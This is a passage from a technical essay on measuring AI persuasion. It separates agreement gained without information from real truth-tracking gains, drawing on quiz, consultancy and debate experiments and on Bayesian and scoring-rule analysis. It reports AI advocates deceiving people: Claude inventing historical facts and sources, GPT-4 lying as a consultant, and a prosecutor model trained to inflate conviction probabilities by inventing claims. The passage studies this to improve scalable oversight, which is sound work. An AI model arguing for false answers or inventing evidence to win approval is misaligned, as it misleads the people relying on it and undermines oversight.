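The choice of questions affects the sign of Claude's D. Without the forecasts, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points on the true side and lowered it by about 19 on the false side, which gives an S of 16.5 and a D of −2.5. Liu and colleagues also tried leaving out the 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly alone. The changes were then +15.3 and −10.9 points, which gives an S of 13.1 and a D of +2.2. Because D changes sign so easily, it is best read as close to zero, whereas S was large every time.

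People also became much more confident after talking to a persuader. Average confidence was 66.5% among those working alone, 75.3% with a human persuader and 78.9% with Claude. Accuracy across both sides combined did not improve, so the increase in confidence, as much as 12 points, was unjustified.

These results come from two models from late 2024 and may not hold for current ones. The newer conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, on several frontier models, show a similar pattern in average belief. Participants even rated a model that argued for a conspiracy as more informative than one that argued against it. However, the conversations against conspiracies produced more of the large changes in belief, so an average can understate the advantage of arguing for the truth.

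### Why agreement and accuracy do not match

Liu and colleagues also report compliance, the share of answers that followed the persuader. With Claude on the true side, compliance was 88.6% but accuracy was 82.4%.

The main reason for the gap is that the study treated the answer that continued the previous two weeks' trend as correct when scoring forecasts for compliance, but used the real outcome when scoring them for accuracy. Fourteen of the 18 outcomes followed the trend. On the other four, a quiz taker who followed a "truthful" persuader counted as compliant and wrong.

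By a rough calculation, this would explain two-thirds of the gap. Compliance with Claude on the true side was 94.0% excluding the forecasts, so it must have been about 78% on the forecasts, which were a third of the questions. If people followed Claude equally often whether or not the trend continued, about 65% of those forecasts would have been right, and overall accuracy would have been about 84.5%. The same calculation for the false side gives 55.4%, close to the reported 55.1%.

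Something else must be involved with the human persuaders, because compliance and accuracy don't match even on the trivia and illusion questions alone. On the true side, compliance was 89.8% but accuracy was 85.4%. On the false side, compliance was 28.2%, which implies an accuracy of 71.8%, but the reported accuracy was 68.5%. The paper does not explain the gap. Both accuracies are about 95% of what compliance implies, which would happen if one answer in twenty was missing and counted as an error for accuracy but not for compliance. This is only a guess, and it conflicts with the paper's definitions, which base both scores on answered questions. If it is right, and people working alone rarely missed a question, the human persuaders' D was probably 2 or 3 points rather than zero, and Claude's would still be close to zero.

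The table uses the accuracies because they reflect what happened and because the people working alone have no compliance score. Mixing the two measures would be a mistake, because comparing Claude's compliance with the accuracy of people working alone gives a D of +1.3, which makes a slight loss look like a slight gain.

### Fading over ten questions

Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people agreed with Claude about 13 points more often, and agreement then fell by about 1 point per question. Agreement with DeepSeek started about 7 points above the human level and fell by 0.8 points per question. Agreement with human persuaders hardly changed.

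The decline was mostly on the false side. Taken at face value, Claude's slopes (1.58 points per question on the false side and 0.45 on the true side) mean that S fell by about 1 point per question while D rose by about 0.6. Applied to the averages in the table, these changes would take S from about 18 points at the first question to 9 at the tenth, and D from about −4 to +1. These estimates are rough because the calculation assumes a steady trend and uses slopes from the compliance scores. But they suggest that D's near-zero average combines early conversations that were mildly misleading with later ones that were harmless or slightly useful.

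People probably learned to distrust the models. Those who had confidently resisted a wrong argument later agreed less often with both Claude and DeepSeek (for DeepSeek, 57.4% of the time, compared with 67.0% otherwise). This comparison was not randomised, and people who resist may be harder to persuade in general. But that alone should produce the same gap with human persuaders, where the gap was less than 1 percentage point.

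Knowing that the partner was an AI may matter less. About nine in ten people recognised Claude or DeepSeek as an AI, but about half of those who chatted with a human also thought their partner was an AI. Those who made this mistake agreed with their partner about as often as those who didn't, and neither group became significantly more resistant to wrong answers, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The models' style may have contributed. A newer Claude model counted repetitive features of phrasing and rhetoric in each set of conversations and found an average of 3.1 for human persuaders, 5.3 for Claude and 5.7 for DeepSeek.

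### What the language analysis explains

The quizzes mixed true and false sides about evenly, so overall agreement measures S. The language analysis by Liu and colleagues therefore examines what drives the agreement shift and provides little evidence about D.

The analysis covered about 10,000 chats. Claude averaged 70 words per chat, and the human persuaders averaged 14. Claude also used longer sentences and harder words, writing at roughly an eighth-grade reading level, compared with third or fourth grade for the humans. The researchers estimated how much of Claude's advantage came through a given feature by multiplying how much more Claude used it by how strongly it predicted agreement.

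Words of total certainty were the only one of the five candidate features that still predicted agreement when the model included all five. Claude used 0.15 more of these words per 100 than people did, and each additional one per 100 was associated with about 10 points more agreement. This difference accounts for roughly 1.4 points of Claude's advantage of about 8. The estimate for length fell from an initial 6.5 points to 4.8 in the joint model, where it was compatible with zero. Claude also hedged less than people did, but hedging did not predict agreement.

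No one randomised the wording, so confident wording may be correlated with something else about how these models argue. DeepSeek used confident words even more than Claude did and was less persuasive, so they are at most a small part of the explanation.

### A hidden story gives a different result

The split was very different in the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues. Judges accepted 40% of the false answers from human consultants. Their overall accuracy was 74%, so they must have accepted about 88% of the true answers if the random assignment divided the sessions evenly. With a baseline near 50%, S was about 14 points and D about 24, which gives a U of 0.37.

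That shift in agreement is almost the same as Claude's in the quiz. A study that measured only overall agreement would have found the two kinds of advocate equally persuasive, though one raised accuracy by 24 points and the other slightly lowered it.

With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 74% of the time when it was honest and 87% when it was dishonest. They accepted 13% of the false answers, so S was −6.5 and D was 30.5. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches a bad lie can be sure the AI is dishonest, but may always have some doubt about an honest one. With fewer than 40 sessions of each kind, a negative shift this size could easily be chance.

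The baseline is less certain than it looks. If it were 60%, as in the larger story experiment, D would fall to 14 for the human consultants and 20.5 for GPT-4, while S would stay the same.

GPT-4's poor lying accounts for part of its large D. GPT-4 also used only 169 of the 500 characters available for quotations in each round, while the human consultants used 402. About a quarter of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. This limited and repetitive quoting may be why judges believed honest GPT-4 less often than honest humans. The human consultants lied well and quoted a lot, so they are the better comparison with the quiz.

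When advocates can quote from a hidden text, the side arguing for the right answer has an advantage it lacked in the quiz. An honest consultant can quote the passage that settles the question, while a dishonest one has to build a case from genuine passages that happen to fit the wrong answer. In the quiz, both sides could offer only assertions, and the rules forbade looking anything up, so an invented source could sound as good as a real one. Claude told one quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that people confused it with the Beagle because he had written about beagles. When another asked for documents to support the claim that Luther was the reformer's first name, Claude described a monastery's registry that listed him as "Brother Luther".

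The quiz also left less room for improvement, but that alone can't explain the difference. Perfect accuracy in the quiz would have produced a D of about 30 points, and Claude achieved none of that. The human consultants achieved about half of the 50 points available to them.

The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference in their results to the quotations. The story judges had far more practice, feedback and time than the quiz takers, and they knew the consultant was lying half the time. More direct evidence comes from the larger story experiment, where AI judges did worst when advocates could argue but not quote.

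## Splitting the effect when judges report probabilities

Yes-or-no verdicts miss much of what an argument does to a judge's beliefs. A judge who goes from 55% to 95% sure of an answer accepts it both times, while a move from 49% to 51% changes the verdict. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) raise this problem for experiments on charts. They suggest asking people for their beliefs directly, because many different beliefs lead to the same choice between two options.

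People may also do better when they report a probability. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants saw an AI's assessment of a criminal defendant, then gave both a probability that the defendant would be arrested again and a yes-or-no prediction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put both answers on one scale and found that the probabilities scored higher. No fixed rule connected a participant's probabilities to their yes-or-no predictions, so the predictions alone would have understated what participants knew.

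### The ideal-judge test

Probabilities allow a simple test for persuasion without information. Suppose the assigned answer is true half the time and the judge knows this. An ideal judge also knows how often each kind of argument turns up for true and for false answers, and updates by Bayes' rule. Its probability for the assigned answer must still average 50% after it hears the advocate.

The proof takes one line. Let m be everything the judge hears in a session and P(m) the chance of hearing it. After m, the ideal judge's probability for the assigned answer is P(true | m). Averaged over all sessions, this is

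Σ P(m) × P(true | m) = Σ P(true and m) = P(true) = ½.

The first step is the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up all the ways the assigned answer can be true. The result holds however skilful the advocate is. If hearing a certain argument makes an ideal judge more confident, then not hearing it must make the judge less confident, and the two changes cancel on average.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same constraint to study how someone can influence a fully rational listener. It calls a set of possible beliefs "Bayes plausible" if it averages to the prior, and proves that rational updating puts no other restriction on it. So if judges end up at 65% on average for the assigned answer, the 15 points above the prior are persuasion without information, which is the agreement shift S measured in probabilities instead of acceptances.

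In an invented example, an advocate argues for 100 true answers and 100 false ones, and finds a supporting quotation for 90 of the true answers and 60 of the false ones. Of the 150 answers with a quotation, 90 are true, so an ideal judge who sees a quotation should be 60% sure the answer is true. Of the 50 answers without one, 10 are true, so the judge should be 20% sure. The ideal judge's average report is (150 × 60% + 50 × 20%) / 200, which is 50%. A credulous judge who reports 90% with a quotation and 40% without one averages 77.5%, which is 27.5 points too high.

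A judge can favor one option before seeing the arguments and still start at 50% for the assigned answer on average, because a coin flip decides which option the advocate is assigned. For example, a judge who starts at 70% for option A gives the assigned answer 70% if the advocate is assigned A and 30% if the advocate is assigned B. But a judge who thinks the advocate is usually right will start above 50% on average, and the excess then reflects this mistaken belief about the experiment as well as any effect of the arguments.

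Passing the test doesn't show that a judge reasons well. A judge who reports 99% in half the sessions and 1% in the rest averages 50%, however often those reports are wrong. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this weaker property global balance in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026). Calibration is stricter. Of the answers to which a judge gives 80%, 80% must be true, and the same must hold for every other probability the judge reports.

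He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply the same constraint to language models that reason with no advocate present. A rational reasoner's initial belief should not predict how that belief will change, so they regress the change in a model's belief on its initial belief. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to move the model further towards the view it already held. They found positive slopes in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject when the models reasoned step by step, and on forecasting questions steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts. A judge could have this failing without leaning towards an advocate, or the reverse. He and colleagues also had a second model read the reasoning and rate the belief it expressed, because they consider models' own confidence figures unreliable, a problem that also affects anyone using an LLM judge's stated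 probabilities.

An average rise in belief is hard to interpret if the advocate argues only one side. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to act as the prosecutor in historical London trials and raise the probability of conviction reported by a model juror as far as possible. With jurors set to start at 10%, the average rise went from 49 points before training to 86 after, and the number of invented claims per case went from about one to more than six.

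The evidence in the cases stayed the same, so the additional 37 points must have come from how the prosecutor selected, presented or invented its material. The ideal-judge test can't measure how much of the full 86 points was unwarranted, though, because the researchers chose the 10% as a setting, not as an estimate of how many defendants were guilty.

### Why yes-or-no counts allow only a weaker conclusion

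An ideal judge's verdicts need not balance in the same way. In the invented example, the ideal judge accepts every answer that comes with a quotation, because such an answer has a 60% chance of being true. It therefore accepts 90% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones. Without the advocate, it would have had to guess and would have accepted 50% of each. The agreement shift is therefore 25 points, the truth-tracking gain is 15 points, and the uninformative share is 0.63, even though the judge has made no error in reasoning.

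The advocate does this by raising the judge's probability just above the threshold in most sessions and letting it fall well below in the others. A more extreme advocate could find a quotation for all 100 true answers and for 99 of the 100 false ones. An ideal judge would then be 50.3% sure that an answer with a quotation was true, and would accept 199 of the 200 answers.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its result honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A fully revealing investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts 60%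 of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. The judge's average belief in guilt is still 60% × 50% + 40% × 0%, or 30%.

An agreement shift in verdicts is still worth reporting, since the judge did accept those false answers. But unlike an average probability above 50%, it can't show that the judge gave the arguments too much weight.

### Information gained and calibration lost

The ideal-judge test covers only the agreement shift. Exaggeration inflates the gap between the judge's average probabilities for true and false assigned answers, so using that gap to measure the informative part would overstate it. In the invented example, the ideal judge averages 56% for true answers and 44% for false ones, a gap of 12 points. Given the same evidence, the credulous judge averages 85% and 70%, a gap of 15 points.

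The log score from the story experiments avoids this problem. Without the penalty for extra rounds, the score is log₂ p, where p is the final probability on the correct answer. A constant 50% scores −1, so the gain from hearing the advocate, in bits, is the average final score plus 1. A judge who was always certain of the correct answer would gain one bit.

Take all the sessions in which the judge reports the same probability s for the assigned answer, and let c be the share of them in which that answer is true. The average gain in those sessions is

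1 + c log₂ s + (1 − c) log₂(1 − s).

Adding and subtracting the score of a judge who reported c splits this into two parts:

gain = [1 − H(c)] − K(c, s)

H(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c)

K(c, s) = c log₂(c/s) + (1 − c) log₂[(1 − c)/(1 − s)]

H(c) is the uncertainty that remains when the chance of truth is c, so the bracketed term is the information in the judge's report. K(c, s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for reporting s when the chance of truth is c. It is zero if s equals c and positive otherwise. The average gain over all the judge's reports is the information in them minus the average penalty for miscalibration. If judges start from their own hunches instead of 50%, we can do the same calculation before and after the advocate speaks to find the change in information and in miscalibration.

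*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives this split for every strictly proper score and credits DeGroot and Fienberg with an earlier version for two outcomes. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can maximise it on average only by reporting honest probabilities. Economists use a similar quantity. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it would reduce a person's losses if they used it optimally, and notes that people often gain less than this because they give an AI's advice too much or too little weight.

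The credulous judge in the example shows how the two parts can pull in opposite directions.

| Reports with and without a quotation | Average for assigned answer | Information (bits) | Miscalibration cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge: 60%, 20% | 50% | 0.09 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Credulous judge: 90%, 40% | 77.5% | 0.09 | 0.37 | −0.28 |
| Credulous judge, general lean removed: 63%, 11% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.01 | +0.08 |

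The credulous judge's reports carry as much information as the ideal judge's, because either set of reports reveals whether there was a quotation. But the credulous judge would have scored better by ignoring the advocate and reporting 50% every time.

The last row of the table links the miscalibration cost to the agreement shift. In that row, the credulous judge's odds are divided by 5.3 in every session, which is just enough to bring the average probability down to 50%. This correction removes nearly all of the miscalibration cost, so the judge's main error was a general lean towards the advocate. The same correction would remove little of the cost for a judge who exaggerates in both directions.

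Judges' scores have worsened in much this way in real consultancies. In the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges' accuracy fell by only 1.4 points after they heard a consultant, but their Brier score rose from 0.266 to 0.335. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. These judges did slightly worse than that before the consultant spoke and much worse afterwards, when they were markedly overconfident at the top of the scale.

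*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after a consultancy, although slightly more of them had switched from a true answer to a false one (22.5%) than from a false answer to a true one (20%). Neither study separates the general lean towards the consultant from overconfidence in both directions. Separating them would require the average probability judges gave the assigned answer, which is easy to calculate and worth publishing.

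### Recovering the loss by recalibration

An experimenter who knows how a judge exaggerates can correct for it. In the invented example, the experimenter could use half of the sessions to measure how often the assigned answer was true when the credulous judge reported 90% and when the judge reported 40%. The rates should be about 60% and 20%. Replacing the judge's reports with those rates in the other half turns the loss of 0.28 bits into a gain of about 0.09. The correction doesn't have to be exact. If the rates in the first half happened to be 64% and 28%, the gain would still be about 0.08.

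The two halves have to be separate because, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn, testing a correction on the same data used to fit it makes calibration look better than it is. Real judges also report many different probabilities, so the experimenter has to group them, and the result can depend on where the groups begin and end. One alternative to grouping is isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the reported probability rises. This changes how sure the judge is but keeps the answers in the judge's order of plausibility, apart from creating some ties.

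The correction should apply to the probability the judge gives the assigned answer, not to the judge's confidence in whichever answer they prefer. Reports of 90% and 10% for the assigned answer are equally confident. If advocates inflate the first kind of report but not the second, pooling them makes the correction too weak for the first and too strong for the second.

Recalibration also can't recover information the judge never picked up. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the example of a forecaster who always says 50% about events whose chances are really 90% or 10%. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, yet misses about half a bit of available information per event. A judge who ignores a decisive quotation loses information in the same way. A correction fitted to one advocate also may not suit another, because an advocate who learns to find quotations for more of the false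 answers makes each quotation weaker evidence.

### Two ways to lose when following advice

Wu and colleagues use recalibration to diagnose what went wrong in an experiment, by comparing a person's score with three others. In the quotation example, the credulous judge scores −1.28. Someone who uses only the base rate scores −1, and an ideal user of the judge's reports scores −0.91, which is the recalibrated score. An ideal user of the evidence itself also scores −0.91. Belief loss is the gap between the last two scores and arises when people fail to tell different pieces of evidence apart. Here it is zero. Optimisation loss is the gap between the judge's actual score and the recalibrated score, and arises when people don't act well on what they have noticed. Here it is the entire loss. Without the recalibrated score, a result below −1 would look the same as if the judge had learned nothing.

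Guo and colleagues make a related split for people who choose between their own answer and an AI's. They define reliance as how often people go with the AI when its answer differs from theirs. Reliance loss is the score people lose by going with the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the score they lose by doing so on the wrong questions. To separate these losses, they calculate the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the participants did.

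They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations had raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. These results call for some caution because the ideal decision-maker in the main calculation was built from the same data, which overstates what anyone could have achieved, though a coarser version led to the same conclusions.

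When judges give verdicts, agreeing too much with the AI can do little harm, because swapping one's own answer for an equally reliable one makes no difference on average. Guo and colleagues point out that if neither the person nor the AI knew anything, every level of reliance would score about the same. When judges report probabilities, however, agreement that goes beyond the evidence always lowers the average score, because it also makes the judge too sure.

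### Bits per round in the story experiments

Michael and colleagues used their judges' probabilities to calculate how much each round helped. For each session, they took log₂ of the ratio of the final to the initial probability on the correct answer. They call the average per round the information conveyed to the judge, but in the terms used above it is the net gain, with the loss from miscalibration already subtracted.

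| Type of session | Average rounds | Bits per round | Approximate total gain | Gain if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| AI consultancy | 4.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| AI debate | 3.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The total is the number of rounds multiplied by the bits per round, so it is rough. The last column is what judges would have gained if they had always reported their group's overall accuracy as their confidence, for example 74% in every human consultancy.

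Judges were right 74% to 80% of the time in human consultancies and both kinds of AI session, which is impossible without information. These settings still show almost no gain in bits per round because judges lost most of the benefit by being too sure. In human consultancies they were overconfident across the scale, while in human debates they were somewhat underconfident below 90%. In all four settings they were overconfident above 90%, where the log score penalizes mistakes most. Someone who gives 99% to the wrong answer scores −6.6, and one such mistake among the 76 AI consultancies would lower their average gain by 0.07 bits, more than their entire gain in the table.

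After the penalty for extra rounds, the average score was −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other settings. Michael and colleagues remark that the average judge in those other settings would have done better to report 50% at the start, which scores −1. The penalty partly explains this, since three extra rounds lower the score by 0.15. Still, judges can be right 74% of the time and have an average score below −1 in the same sessions.

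### What an advocate gains by arguing for the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues look at the judge's probabilities from the advocate's side. If developers train an AI to win a judge's approval, what matters is whether it wins more approval with true answers than with false ones. Their agent score difference is

log p(true side) − log p(false side),

where the first p is the judge's probability for the true answer after an advocate has argued for it, and the second is the judge's probability for the false answer after an advocate has argued for that. The two figures come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 100%. An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't depend on how often the advocate happens to be right.

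In their example, a judge believes a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The agent score difference, using natural logarithms, is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 gets the same result, because the measure depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It therefore doesn't distinguish a credulous judge from a suspicious one. If the advocate is assigned the true and false answers equally often, the first judge gives the assigned answer an average probability of 70%, which is 20 points more than an ideal judge would, and the second gives it 35%, which is 15 points less than an ideal judge would.

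Their second measure, the expected agent score, does reflect the level of agreement. It is the average of the two logarithms, weighted by how often the advocate argues for each side. With equal weights, it is −0.37 for the credulous judge and −1.06 for the suspicious one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues intended it to measure the advocate's ability, but the two measures, reported together with equal weights, serve roughly the same purpose as D and S.

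The published scores are weighted differently, on the assumption that the advocate argues more often for whichever side earns a higher reward. A difference of 0.29 in favour of the truth would lead it to argue for the truth 57% of the time. This is a reasonable model of how training might shape an advocate, but the expected score then mixes the level of agreement with the advantage of being right.

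The experiment with school mathematics used 100 questions from the GSM8K collection, GPT-4o mini as the judge, and five advocates (two Claude models, each with and without the calculator, and DeepSeek-V3). The scores were based on squared errors to avoid infinite values, so the difference can range from −2 to 2. With no advocate, it was 1.24, which implies that the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81%. After a single argument, it was 1.23. In consultancy, it fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, depending on who spoke first and the number of turns. In debate, it was between 1.37 and 1.42.

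Consultancy therefore removed most of the advantage that the judge's own knowledge would have given a truthful advocate. The expected agent score was consistently high under consultancy, so the judge was agreeing with consultants on both sides. The judge's expected score was also worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute the gap between consultancy and a single argument to the conversation, but the instructions differed too. They told consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge. They told advocates who gave a single argument to argue as well as they could and to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right. The consultants may have been more willing to argue without regard for correctness, which could also explain the gap.

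Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on models convincingly imitating honest and dishonest behaviour when told to, and that results from current models may not carry over to more capable ones. The published figures are averages, which could hide a few questions on which lying is very advantageous, so the researchers suggest that future studies also report the worst cases.

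## When trusting the advocate is reasonable

In consultancy, half of the assigned answers are false, but an AI system that chooses its own answers may be right far more than half the time. Someone who knows this can sensibly accept an answer without following the argument for it, as people do with a pharmacist or an encyclopedia. In a consultancy experiment, the same habit produces a large agreement shift. A critic could therefore object that S penalises judges for a policy that serves them well outside the experiment.

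The objection is a good one, and how far it goes depends largely on how often the advocate is right.

### How often the advocate has to be right

Suppose the advocate argues for the true answer on a share π of the questions. Listening helps the judge when it leads them to accept a true answer they would have rejected, and hurts when it does the same for a false one. The change in accuracy is therefore

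π(H − H₀) − (1 − π)(F − F₀).

When π is one half, this is the truth-tracking gain D. If the advocate raises acceptance of both true and false answers, the gains and losses cancel at

π* = (F − F₀) / [(H − H₀) + (F − F₀)],

and listening pays whenever π is higher than that. Written with S and D, the break-even point is π* = ½(1 − D/S). So if an effect is purely uninformative, listening pays as soon as the advocate is right more than half the time. A larger S raises the stakes but doesn't move the break-even point.

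In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, π* was about 0.55 (±0.12) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.50 (±0.2) for the human persuaders and 0.68 (±0.13) for DeepSeek v3. These approximate margins are estimated from the published standard deviations and cover only sampling error, but they are wide enough to make the differences uncertain.

These standards are fairly easy to meet. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let the same version of Claude choose which side to argue on a sample of school mathematics problems, and it argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time. If it had been right that often in the quiz, and people had responded to its arguments in the same way, they would have been about 80% accurate, compared with 70% for people working alone.

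The break-even point also explains some earlier results. In the used-car experiment it was about 0.47, and the AI was right on 75% of the cars, so the fuller display helped. It was 0.54 for the plain explanations that Cai and colleagues attached to answers about images, but only 47% of those answers were right, so the explanations lowered accuracy. The human consultants who could quote from a hidden story lowered acceptance of false answers from about 50% to 40%, so listening to them helped however often they were right.

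Random assignment probably makes the estimate of π* too low. It makes the advocate defend falsehoods on easy questions as well as hard ones, and judges can often resist on the easy ones. An advocate that picks its own side will make most of its mistakes on hard questions, where the judge may also be drawn to the wrong answer. F would then be higher than in the experiment, and the advocate would have to be right more often before listening to it helped the judge.

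### How readily a judge should accept

A judge who knows π can do better than either ignoring the advocate or responding as the quiz takers did. With the two bell curves of signal detection theory, an answer of plausibility x is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from the true curve as from the false one. The judge should accept it if it is more likely to be true than false, which means

π × e^(d'x) > 1 − π.

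Solving for x gives the best threshold:

c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d'

The best threshold is zero when the advocate is right half the time, and it falls as the advocate becomes more reliable. Claude's listeners had a d' of 1.06. If Claude had been right 90% of the time, their best threshold would have been about −2.07. At that threshold, they would have accepted 99.5% of true answers and 94% of false ones, and been right 90.2% of the time. Accepting every answer would have made them right 90% of the time, so judging carefully would have added only about 0.2 percentage points.

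The formula also works backwards. Given a judge's d' and c, it gives the reliability for which that threshold would have been ideal:

π = 1 / (1 + e^(c × d'))

| Persuader | Listening pays if right more than | Listeners acted as if right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 60% |
| Humans | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 68% | 61% |

Claude's listeners therefore acted as if it were right about 60% of the time. The true figure was 50%, but 60% was a reasonable guess, since they had been told only that the partner's input might or might not help. Acting on that guess lowered their accuracy by about 1.5 points compared with a neutral threshold. If Claude had been right 90% of the time, the same listeners would have been much too sceptical, scoring 80% when they could have scored 90% by always deferring to it. The critic is therefore partly right, because an agreement shift of nearly 14 points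 doesn't show that people were gullible.

The trust DeepSeek's listeners placed in it is harder to justify. They acted as if it were right 61% of the time, but listening was better than working alone only if it was right more than 68% of the time. Even if the 61% estimate had been correct, listening would have left them nearly 2 points worse off. Although reasonable trust can justify a lower threshold, it can't make up for getting worse at telling true answers from false ones.

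Implied trust is only a rough guide to what judges believe, because it relies on the two bell curves. The ideal judge in the quotation example knew that the advocate was right exactly half the time, and accepted 90% of true answers and 60% of false ones. Applied to those rates, the formula gives an implied trust of 69%. The judges in the human consultancies also knew that half of the assignments were false, and the formula gives 66% for them. They may have trusted the consultants too much, or the bell curves may describe their evidence poorly. Experimenters who want to know what judges believe about the advocate should ask them directly, before and after the session.

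### A judge who believes everything

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme version of reasonable trust, which they call OpenTrust. The AI chooses which answer to argue for, and the judge always believes it. Because current models are quite truthful, OpenTrust would score better than almost any serious method in which a weak judge oversees a strong model, even though it is equivalent to having no oversight.

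This judge accepts 100% of true answers and 100% of false ones. If the AI is right more often than the judge would be alone, accepting its answers makes the judge more accurate, which is a good result for someone who just wants the answer.

A judge who accepts every answer can't measure how often the AI is right, because the AI gets a perfect score whether its true accuracy is 95% or 60%. A judge whose threshold is ideal for an advocate who is right 90% of the time is only slightly more useful. If that advocate's accuracy fell to 60% and the judge kept the same threshold, the share of answers the judge approved would fall only from 99% to 97%.

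Training has a similar problem. Under OpenTrust, the agent score difference is zero, so a model trained on the judge's approval gets no extra reward for being right. Trusting the model was reasonable because it was already honest, but the training would do nothing to keep it honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to judging oversight methods by accuracy when the AI picks its own side, because the results depend heavily on how current models happen to behave.

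The objection that trusting the advocate is reasonable applies to people seeking answers, but not to evaluators. An evaluator can't assume that the advocate is usually right, because the evaluation is supposed to establish whether that is true.

### When the consultant picks its side

Kenton and colleagues tested a less extreme setup, called open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. They reused their existing consultancies instead of running new sessions, keeping those where the assigned answer matched the one the consultant would have given if asked directly. Judges' accuracy was high when the consultant had chosen correctly and low when it had chosen wrongly. Weak judges noticed a wrong choice much more often when a second model argued against it.

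The original figures contained an error. In a public discussion of the paper, the researcher who proposed open consultancy suggested that weak judges would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. Kenton and colleagues checked their code and found that they had selected sessions using the answer the weak judge would have given instead of the consultant's answer. In those sessions the consultant was telling the judge what the judge already thought, so some of the agreement may have had little to do with persuasion.

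When they fixed this, the weak judges became roughly as accurate as the consultant was when it answered directly. Open consultancy was then more accurate overall than the version with an opponent. But a judge that only matches the consultant's accuracy has added nothing. If it catches some of the consultant's wrong answers, it must also reject about as many right ones.

The researcher who proposed the format sees it as a way to find out what a model believes rather than to catch its mistakes. For that purpose, the crucial question is whether a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible would keep arguing for what it believes or learn to argue for whichever answer is easier to defend. The experiment can't settle this because Kenton and colleagues did not train the consultant.

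In the quiz, people accepted 82% of Claude's true answers and 45% of its false ones, so an advocate who had to either always tell the truth or always argue for the false answer would persuade people more often by telling the truth. An advocate who could choose question by question would persuade them even more often by telling the truth on most questions and arguing for the false answer wherever people already leaned towards it, which is also where they most need correcting.

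### What people learn from a track record

Trust is easier to justify if it depends on how often the advocate has been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments on whether people's trust works this way. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence from 0 for a guess to 100 for certainty. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered each again. The instructions included a warning that the advisor "may not always be correct".

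The advisor established its record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. For these, the researchers chose two questions that the participant had confidently got right and two that the participant had confidently got wrong, and the advisor agreed with the participant on two of the four. On the fifth question, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the advisor's answer.

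| Experiment and advisor | Told the right answers? | Advisor right 4 of 4 | Right 2 of 4 | Right 0 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

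In the first experiment, with 123 students, participants had little confidence on the fifth question (21 out of 100 on average). The advisor was right about it half the time. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they followed advisors with a perfect record far more often than advisors who had always been wrong. Even so, 61% accepted the answer of an advisor who had been wrong on all four earlier questions. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure participants were.

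The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that participants never learned the correct answers. This time, the track record made no difference.

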